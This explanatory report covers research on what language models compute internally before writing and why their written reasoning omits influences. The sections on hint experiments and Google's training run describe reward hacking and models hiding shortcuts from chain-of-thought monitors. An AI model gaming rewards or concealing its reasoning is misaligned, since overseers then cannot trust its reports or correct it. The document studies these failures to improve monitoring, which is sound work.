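# Reading a language model's intermediate results before it writes them, and what its written reasoning leaves out

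## What is an intermediate result, and where is it before it is written?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read that reasoning to check the answer and to watch for misbehaviour. But between one written word and the next, the network does a long calculation on lists of numbers, working out values and concepts that may appear in the text later or not at all. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside neural networks, has produced tools for reading some of these hidden results and testing whether the answer depends on them. People disagree about how far to trust the readings, partly because they use words such as "before" and "knows" loosely. Defining those words precisely requires some knowledge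 of how the network works.

### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token is usually a whole word. The fixed list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. Given a string of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the string "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. A model writes everything this way, including its reasoning.

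One run of the string through the network is a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a stack of layers: 12 in the smallest version of GPT-3, 96 in the largest, and more in later models. At each token's position the network keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack it encodes little more than which token stands at that position, and each layer then adds something to it. In a simplified form of the equation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for layer k:

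h(k) = h(k−1) + a(k) + m(k)

Here h(k) is the vector after layer k, a(k) is what the layer's attention component adds, and m(k) is what its multi-layer perceptron adds. The multi-layer perceptron is a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers only add, the vector after layer 40 equals the starting vector plus the contributions of forty layers. What layer 10 adds is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. The numbers at a given layer and position are called the model's activations, or its hidden state.

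Attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another. At each position, it computes the relevance of that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what they hold. A position never receives information from later tokens. Attention in layer k+1 uses the other positions as layer k left them. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the last position's vector into a score for each vocabulary token. The model converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

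The written token therefore records only a small part of what the model computed to produce it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector at a single layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the model samples "all", the text doesn't show how likely "the" was. The vectors remain available after the token is chosen, and attention gives every later position access to them. New tokens don't change them, because no position receives information from later ones. At the two-hundredth word, the model can therefore use both the previous 199 words and whatever it computed at each of them.

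This access is limited because later positions can use a result only in layers above the one where it first appears. If a result first appears in layer 60 of an 80-layer model, later positions have at most twenty layers in which to use it. To make the result available to all eighty layers, the model has to write it down as a token. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. On this account, it serves as working memory. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, likewise describes the generated tokens as external memory, and adds that models also keep and update internal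 states while they write.

At first, users obtained such text by asking for it in the prompt. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained specifically to reason at length in text before it answers or acts. In one stage of this training, the model attempts problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics or logic, and developers reward correct answers. According to Korbak and colleagues, the reasoning text gets no direct supervision at this stage, so training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, much as it shapes the activations. This training does not require the text to be a full record of the model's computation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the chain of thought as one observable trace of the computation, with no guarantee that it exposes the model's internal state.

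### Two problems with an unstated middle

This report repeatedly uses two small problems from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. The first is to calculate (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The usual way is to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. The second is to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The usual way to reach the answer, 8, is to first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

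An intermediate result is something to be worked out on the way to an answer, like the values 21 and 42 or the concept "spider". A two-hop question, like the one about the legs, chains two facts through an unstated link called the bridge.

An intermediate result has to be worked out only if the method of solving the problem uses it. Someone who multiplies out the bracket gets 8 + 34 + 7 and reaches 49 without calculating 21. A network that has met "webs", "legs" and "eight" together often enough might go straight from the first two to the third. Whether a given model follows a particular method is an empirical question, and it can be hard to settle. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) studied two-step sums with single digits in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and found that the model used the input numbers only in its later layers. That pattern is equally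 compatible with a calculation in steps and with a memorised table that lists an answer for each combination of inputs.

The backwards-only rule limits where an intermediate result can be. At the word "animal" in the spider sentence, the network has not yet received "spins webs", so a spider could only be a guess at that position. The concept can first be settled at "spins" or "webs", and it can appear at any later position. In the sum, 21 cannot appear before the token "17", and 42 cannot appear before the "2". The rule does not determine where a particular model does the work between those points and the answer.

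### Earlier layer, earlier position, or never written

A report that a model had the value 21 before writing it could mean that 21 was present in an earlier layer of the same forward pass. Suppose a model answers the sum at once, with "49" as its first token after the equals sign. If it followed the ordinary route, its activations held 21 some layers before 42, and 42 some layers before 49. Lens readouts, which turn activations into ranked lists of words, show this order in Claude Opus 4.5. This sense of "before" is weak when the value is also the next token the model writes. Any model has to work out which token to write before writing it, so finding 21 a few layers before the model writes "21" adds nothing to what the text shows.

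A stronger claim is that the result was present at an earlier token position, several words or lines before the model wrote it. The clearest small example in *Verbalizable Representations* is a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers could already decode "fight" from the activations at the start of the second line. When they replaced it with "light" inside the network, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was already influencing the words leading up to it. Similarly, when a model writes "21" in the first line of a chain of thought and "49" in the third, its activations may have contained both numbers by the end of the question, or neither.

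In the spider example, the model writes "8" and stops. It may have computed the bridge, but it never writes it down, so the phrase "before it is written" is not strictly accurate.

A single finding can fit several of these descriptions. If "spider" is present in layer 30 at the token "webs", it is at an earlier layer and an earlier position than the ones that yield "8", and it is never written. The descriptions still have different consequences for someone who relies on the text. If a result passes through the lower layers on its way to becoming the next token, the text is no worse as a record. If a result is present many positions ahead, the text records it late, and the written steps may come after the matter is decided. If a result is never written, readers can't recover it from the text, however carefully they read.

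### Decodable, used, reported

"The model knows that the animal is a spider" combines three claims that need separate evidence, because any one of them can be true when the other two are false. The result is decodable if researchers can recover it from the model's activations, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from them. The model uses the result if its output depends on that internal state. Researchers test this by removing part of the state (ablation) or replacing it with the state from another run (activation patching). The result is reported if the word "spider" appears in the text.

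A probe can find a concept at one position in the text while the model uses it at another. For example, a probe might find "spider" at the last word of the sentence, "is", even though the answer depends entirely on what attention had already fetched from "webs". Merin found this with a similar prompt, "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which required Qwen2.5-7B to go from the city to its country to the capital without writing the country. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the whole state at that token with the state from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer through layer 20. The same replacement at the city's token, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts.

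"Used" therefore describes a representation at a particular place, not a fact in general. *Verbalizable Representations* gives a second example. The researchers gave Claude short passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. They could read "Spanish" from the activations in all three cases. When they replaced that representation with the one for "French", Claude's answer to the author question changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Information about the language clearly guided the continuation too, but through something other than the component the researchers had read and altered.

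Decoding can also succeed because the probe detects traces of the inputs needed to compute a result, rather than the result itself. For example, a probe for "spider" might respond to a leftover trace of the word "webs". This is a serious concern because in Merin's experiments every token that he varied in a prompt left a trace in the activations at the last position, including an irrelevant number and a colour word.

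In the reverse case, the model uses "spider" in a form that the researcher's tool cannot detect. Claude can break lines of text at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the line's length. In the same study of Claude, the lens readout contained no number words during this task. When the prompt asked for the length outright, number words appeared at twenty positions in one passage. Such a lens covers only concepts that have their own token in the vocabulary, so the activations may hold other information even when the readout is empty. Probes can also miss information. Merin made sets of ten prompts that differed in a single digit. By comparing prompts within a set, he could identify the digit from the activations at the last token with 79 to 96 percent accuracy, depending on the model. Probes given one prompt at a time reached 52 percent at best, even after training on some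 45,000 questions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar problem in image-processing transformers that count objects. Patching middle-layer states changed the count, although probes recovered little from them. Probes recovered more from final-layer states, but patching those had little effect on the count.

Decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to work from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 study deleted the information that a probe had found and observed that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depended on that information. The decoded information may also differ from what the model writes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes could recover the correct answer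 while the model was generating a wrong one. In the spider example, a probe would find "8" in the activations while the model wrote "6".

A model can also report an intermediate result that it didn't use. It might produce "8" from the bare association between webs and legs and then, when someone asks for an explanation, write that the animal is a spider and spiders have eight legs. The explanation is true and contains the right intermediate result, but that result played no part in producing the answer. It may not even have been decodable at the time, since the network could have worked it out afterwards. If the sentence about the spider comes before the answer, it is harder to tell by reading whether the model used it. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the written reasoning and observing whether the answer changes; if it seldom does, the answer may not depend on the reasoning. Even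 then, once "spider" is in the text, the model can draw on it at every later position, so a remark that contributed nothing to one answer can become an input to the next.

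## Why does written reasoning leave out things the model has worked out?

A model that completes the spider sentence with "8" has left out a step, without necessarily hiding anything. Omission means that the text does not mention something that influenced the answer. Concealment means that the model leaves something out because of what a reader might do on learning it, such as withhold a reward. Researchers can show omission with evidence of the influence and a text that lacks it, but to show concealment they also need evidence that the omission depends on the reader, for instance that the model writes more openly when nobody is checking.

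### Steps that fit inside the network

The simplest reason a model leaves out an intermediate result is that it doesn't need to write the result down to use it. When calculating (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, for example, a model can use 21 and 42 without writing them, as long as enough layers remain after the ones where they appear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model was given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" and wrote 27. Components that responded to 4 + 5 favored writing "9" by default. But because the rest of the expression called for a multiplication, the same components also triggered a further calculation that used 9 as its input, and the model wrote 27 instead of 9.

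The number of steps a model can fit in its layers without writing them down depends on its no-CoT ability, meaning how well it does when it must answer at once. Korbak and colleagues separate the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model has to write some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough, but it may also write steps on an easier task that it could have left out.

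A model can also leave factors out of its written reasoning when it can't do the task without writing out some steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient from laboratory values. The model may need written steps to convert the values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, without having to mention it in the chain of thought.

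### A narrow channel

A token carries the maximum of log2(100,000), or about 17, bits only if every token was equally likely, so ordinary text carries far less. A token to which the model gave probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. In the textbook example, "all" had a probability of 0.44, so writing it conveys about 1.2 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, and the network has one such vector at every layer and position. Much of that may be redundant or irrelevant to the answer, but no chain of thought of ordinary length could reproduce it all. Bürger and colleagues say that putting every influence into words would mean transcribing the entire forward pass, and they ask only that the text name the key factors.

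The narrow channel means the model must leave some things out, but it is a poor explanation for why any particular fact is missing. The word "spider" takes at most 17 bits. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve reasoning models whose median chain of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a sentence about what swayed the answer.

### What training rewards

Much of this omission comes from training. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people writing out an argument omit most of what they thought. Later training on problems with a clear right answer, known as reinforcement learning, doesn't require the model to write down everything it has worked out.

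Korbak and colleagues also describe pressures that affect the reasoning indirectly. Developers often train a model's final answers to score well with a preference model, a second network that imitates human ratings. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so a habit of sounding agreeable can spread from the answers to the reasoning. Developers may also penalize length to save computing costs, which can lead the model to cut important steps. Neither pressure targets a particular fact, and the model doesn't need a motive to leave one out.

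### Two routes to 95

Training can also teach a model one process for doing a task and a separate one for explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The network had calculated the sum differently. To trace the calculation, the researchers built a replacement model, an approximate copy of the network made of components called features, many of which people can label by looking at the inputs that activate them. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a third for a sum near 92. The other path found the last digit exactly. A feature for a number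 ending in 9 fed one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The middle feature of the exact path works like a memorised entry in an addition table, and neither path carries a 1.

The model also used the same table entry when nobody had asked for a sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it used the entry to predict the year of publication, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the network uses this feature. The full account of 36 + 59 is less certain, because it is a simplified description of the replacement model rather than the network itself. Lindsey and colleagues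 got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The part they did not trace could in principle contain a carrying procedure, although they found the same features when they repeated the analysis on the conversation that included the question about method.

The model's explanation was wrong, but the experiment gives no reason to call it deception. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, while training directly formed whatever circuits gave the right numbers. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer.

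A model can also settle on an answer before it writes the steps that appear to lead there. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post on the same research, mentions a maths problem in which Claude chose the number first and then found a calculation that ended in it. The written steps in such a case may be valid, but they leave out why the model chose the number.

A milder kind of omission occurs when a model reaches its answer by several parallel paths and describes only one, so everything in the text can be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) considers a model that has received a hint about the answer to a question. The model may have several paths to its answer, only one of which uses the hint, and write out a different one. Or it may have a single path that depends on the hint and run out of its token budget before mentioning the hint. The paper's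 proposed metric cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require a setting where researchers already knew which paths were active.

### How often models admit to using a hint

Researchers use hints because they can control exactly what they add to the prompt. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer changes to that option, they count the hint as used and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues (2025), used six types of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space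 is an unlikely explanation.

In March 2026, Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Young asked each of 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One text hint cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The other text hints put an answer key in the question's metadata, gave the letter an automatic grader expected, or offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access to the key. The text hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the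 rate.

| Type of hint | Cases in which it moved the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules and three other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader's expected letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
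| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two ways of judging differ most on the professor hint. The keyword rules count any mention of an expert's opinion as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but then often presented the answer as the result of their own reasoning. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader criterion, and that the model may have changed. Because results for a single model differ this much, the higher rates in the newer study are not evidence that newer models are more open.

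Some answers may also have switched by chance. Young ran each question once per condition, with settings that remove most of the randomness in choosing tokens. But Bürger and colleagues point out that any change to the prompt can still alter a token early in the reasoning and send the text on a different course, so the answer may flip even though the hint played no part. A sixth manipulation in Young's study provides a rough check. Moving the target option to first place, with no hint in words, switched the answer to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance flips are about as frequent with the other hints, they explain at most 186 of the 650 cases involving an earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgement in about 420 of the 650, so chance can't account for all the unacknowledged switches. However, nobody can say whether the hint changed any particular one of those 420 answers.

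These experiments show that models leave hints out of their written reasoning, but they offer little evidence that models do this to hide them. A model that simply wanted to hide misconduct would presumably not mention unauthorised access, yet the models acknowledged that hint most often by one method of judging and second most often by the other. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to discuss.

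Young interprets another result as suppression. By a keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The gap matters to anyone who sees only the answer, but it isn't enough to show suppression. The prompt had told the models to select one option, and a short answer to such a request leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

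### Silence when the model needed its reasoning

Another weakness of hint experiments is that a model can pick the hinted option without reasoning, so its chain of thought may be a justification for a choice it has already made. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains the failures in earlier studies, and that the chain of thought becomes a good guide to the model's reasoning once the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues set out to test that claim.

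They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 items in a patient's record. For each item they compared p11, the rate of correct answers when the prompt contained it, with p01, the rate when they had removed it. In both conditions the model reasoned in writing. From these they calculated

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50 percent of its attempts when the record states the patient's sex, and in 40 percent when it doesn't. Then R is 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The true share may be higher, because the model may also have relied on it when other evidence would have been enough. If far fewer than a fifth of the correct chains of thought use the patient's sex as a reason, the written reasoning is leaving it out. To exclude chains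 of thought that justify a choice already made, the researchers kept only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1 percent when it had to answer at once.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, still left out factors that influenced its answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of its correct thyroid diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent, but the chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. The researchers used a second language model to judge this, and counted an item only if the reasoning actively used it, since models often copy out the whole record before they begin. In a separate task with 48 possible diseases, the model also tended to leave out the influence of sex and age.

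Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the item acted only at the end, after the model had written its reasoning. They took chains of thought written without the item and cut them off where the model had settled on an answer. They then inserted the item into the prompt, held the internal state of the reasoning fixed and made the model answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14 percent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the text didn't mention the item. *Thought Branches* (2025) had raised a possibility that would fit this result, that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over the course of the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

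Their result rules out the after-the-fact account as a general explanation, at least in models of this size, but it doesn't show that the models are concealing anything. The text didn't mention the thyroxine field either, which is hardly a sensitive subject, so a trained reluctance to cite a patient's sex wouldn't by itself explain the omissions. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become reliable only when a factor itself takes many consecutive forward passes to work out. If so, the text could still omit any influence that a model can take into account more quickly.

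### Training on the reasoning itself

The clearest evidence that training can make a model leave things out of its written reasoning comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main figures. To estimate the effect of training on the written reasoning itself, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It studied reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

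During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. Hacking itself did not decline. Characteristics of solutions that go with it became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those characteristics, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. On that rough estimate, much of the drop in vocabulary came from reasoning that still disclosed the shortcut but in fewer or different words. A monitor that searched for words associated with hacking would have wrongly indicated that hacking was declining.

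Google also did a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than training in general. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that directly supervising the reasoning might have this effect. Models can also leave things out when there is no direct pressure on the text. Young reports an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models rewarded only for outcomes learned to exploit hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

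Google's run comes closer to concealment than the hint experiments do, because whether the model left something out depended on whether training acted on the text. But such training can make certain wordings rarer even if nothing in the network represents a reader who might object. To show that the model was concealing something from a reader, researchers would have to find such a representation and show that the omission depended on it, or show that the same model writes openly when it represents its reasoning as private.

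## How many steps can a model take without writing them down?

The more a model can compute before it writes its next token, the more its text can leave out. Researchers measure this no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) ability by making a model answer immediately and giving it problems with more and more steps. For instance, they might ask for the value of (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, require the first token of the reply to be the answer, "49", and then lengthen the expression until the model starts to fail. It is hard to stop a model from reasoning in writing, and harder to show that a problem with three steps on paper took three steps in the network.

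### Making a model answer at once

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a recent OpenAI model with its reasoning effort set to low and a prompt that told it not to plan, check or reconsider anything, and to put the answer in its first token. The model produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

Unwritten steps are easiest to study when the answer is a single token, because the model has no room to write any of them down. If the answer is a computer program, the model can use the first lines as working memory for the rest, much as it would use a chain of thought. The researchers therefore separated 31 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with short answers from six that call for longer ones.

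Researchers commonly vary the number of steps in two ways. They can write questions with a known number of steps, such as two-, three- and four-hop questions, though the network may take a different number of steps to answer them. They can also rank problems by how long people take to solve them. This works for ordinary mathematics and programming, but the result is in minutes, which nobody can reliably convert into steps.

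### Right answers without the hops

A model can get a two-hop question right without making either hop. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two hops are recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could give that answer without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. By the paper's analysis, 85 percent of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

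To build a test without them, Yang and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and picked pairs of facts that are well known separately but seldom appear together. They dropped questions whose bridge is obvious from the wording, such as the country of the University of Washington, and questions like the Johansson one, where a simpler fact about the same person gives the same answer. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and removed any question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in even one document, under any of their names. They also removed questions that a model could guess without seeing the starting entity.

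They then scored each model only on questions where it could give both single facts, because a model that can't give someone's birth date will fail the two-hop question however well it can chain facts. They also discarded any reply in which the model wrote the bridge before the answer.

The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The best of the 41 models answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They answered only 5 or 6 percent correctly when the bridge was a year, for example when they had to name the Nobel laureate in literature from the year of someone's birth. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. With a chain of thought, the models did much better, and about equally well for every kind of bridge.

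The country figure rests on only 166 of the 7,232 questions that survived the filter, while in 6,975 the intermediate answer is a year. The filter also can't guarantee that the two ends of a question never appeared together in a model's training data, since most developers keep that data private. However, the strong country results held up when Yang and colleagues used Google to extend the search to the whole web. To explain why years are so much harder, they cite a theoretical result that predicts the difficulty, but its proof covers only single-layer transformers.

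The models tested were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their scores are weak evidence of current models' limits. The lasting finding is that "can do two-hop reasoning" is too broad a description, because a model may chain facts reliably through one kind of bridge entity and almost never through another.

### What it takes to learn the hops

Researchers can only estimate what a commercial model's training data contained. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented people. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text stated every fact ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and included a random selection of questions that chained two, three or four facts, with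 answers but no intermediate steps. The test questions used combinations of facts that were not in the training questions.

The models learned to answer all three kinds of question, but the longer chains required far more examples. The table shows the smallest amount of training that Yao and colleagues tried that brought accuracy above 80 percent. The totals follow from the design, in which 100 people can start a chain and each hop offers 20 relations.

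| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The change was abrupt. With half of the two million four-hop questions, accuracy was still only 6.3 percent.

Each extra hop increased the data needed roughly tenfold, yet the models had to see a smaller share of the possible questions each time, so they weren't simply memorising more of the table. In a follow-up experiment, Yao and colleagues kept the chains at four hops but fixed the first two relations, so that every question began in the same way. The original 20,000 questions were then enough. The models had needed more data mostly because there were more ways to combine relations, and much less because the chains were longer.

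Longer chains also need more layers. When Yao and colleagues examined a trained four-hop model, they found that the people along the chain appeared one after another, from lower layers to higher ones. They also proved a lower bound suggesting that the number of layers a transformer needs to work this way grows in proportion to the number of hops. The network can't look up Robert's teacher until it has found Robert, so the second lookup has to happen in a higher layer than the first.

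These numbers are hard to apply to a large model. Ordinary text contains far more than twenty relations, but it also mixes easier problems with harder ones, and Yao and colleagues found that introducing shorter chains before longer ones greatly reduced the data needed. The experiment does show that a network can learn to chain facts internally from questions and answers alone.

### From hops to minutes

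For mathematics and other tasks with no agreed number of hops, researchers use a time horizon. They estimate how long each problem takes a person, fit a curve to the model's success rate as problems get longer, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method to easy competition problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, based on a median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. In a January 2026 post, Greenblatt reported that recent models could also immediately answer some two-hop and three-hop questions about real facts.

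Redwood Research used a wider range of tasks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and found that the no-CoT horizon doubled about once a year. The horizon for software tasks on which models may reason in writing had doubled about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes this to written reasoning, which produced most of the progress since then. The median forecast from Redwood Research's data up to April 2026 was that the no-CoT horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

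GPT-6 Astra passed it in September 2026. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so the data hardly showed where it would begin to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. With only one imaginary benchmark, it would have been about an hour. When a commenter questioned the assumption, the researchers replied that the original curve wasn't informative either, and that Astra already failed at some much shorter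 puzzles.

The raw scores don't depend on any imaginary tasks, and they show a large jump.

| Task, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

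The prompts for the two models differed, which may explain a little of the gap but hardly most of it. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. It improved far less on the number puzzles, and its horizon on KenKen alone was about 15 seconds. An average horizon of half an hour therefore doesn't mean the model can do every half-hour task without writing out its steps.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

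A model that isn't allowed to reason in writing can still benefit from extra, meaningless tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small transformers on a version of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the models solved instances that they could not solve without the dots. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training examples.

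The dots carry no information, but each one is another position at which the network runs through all its layers. Different positions can check different triples, and the last position can collect the results. Filler tokens don't add layers, so the number of layers still limits a long calculation in which each step needs the previous one. Filler should therefore help most with work that the network can split across positions, as in 3SUM.

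A later study, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024), tried to decode what such a model computes at the filler positions. The filler character ranked first in the model's predictions there, but the tokens of the missing written solution ranked just below it. This is encouraging for reading hidden steps, but the model had learned from written solutions to the same problem, which made it more likely to do its hidden work in a similar form. If a model developed its own use for filler, its hidden work might not resemble a written solution.

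Recent models benefit from filler without such preparation. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, the researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of the question. The model scored 77.1 percent in competition mathematics without filler. Ten numbers raised the score by 2.1 percentage points, a hundred by 9.5, and five hundred by 12.4. A thousand gave no further gain. The gain was at most 3.7 points on difficult science questions, and ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points on a small set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

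Repeating the question can help for a related reason. When a model first reads (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, its computation at the "4" can't use anything that comes later. In a second copy, the "4" comes after the whole problem has already appeared once, so the model can begin useful work at every token of that copy. In late 2025, Greenblatt reported gains in mathematics from both methods in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*.

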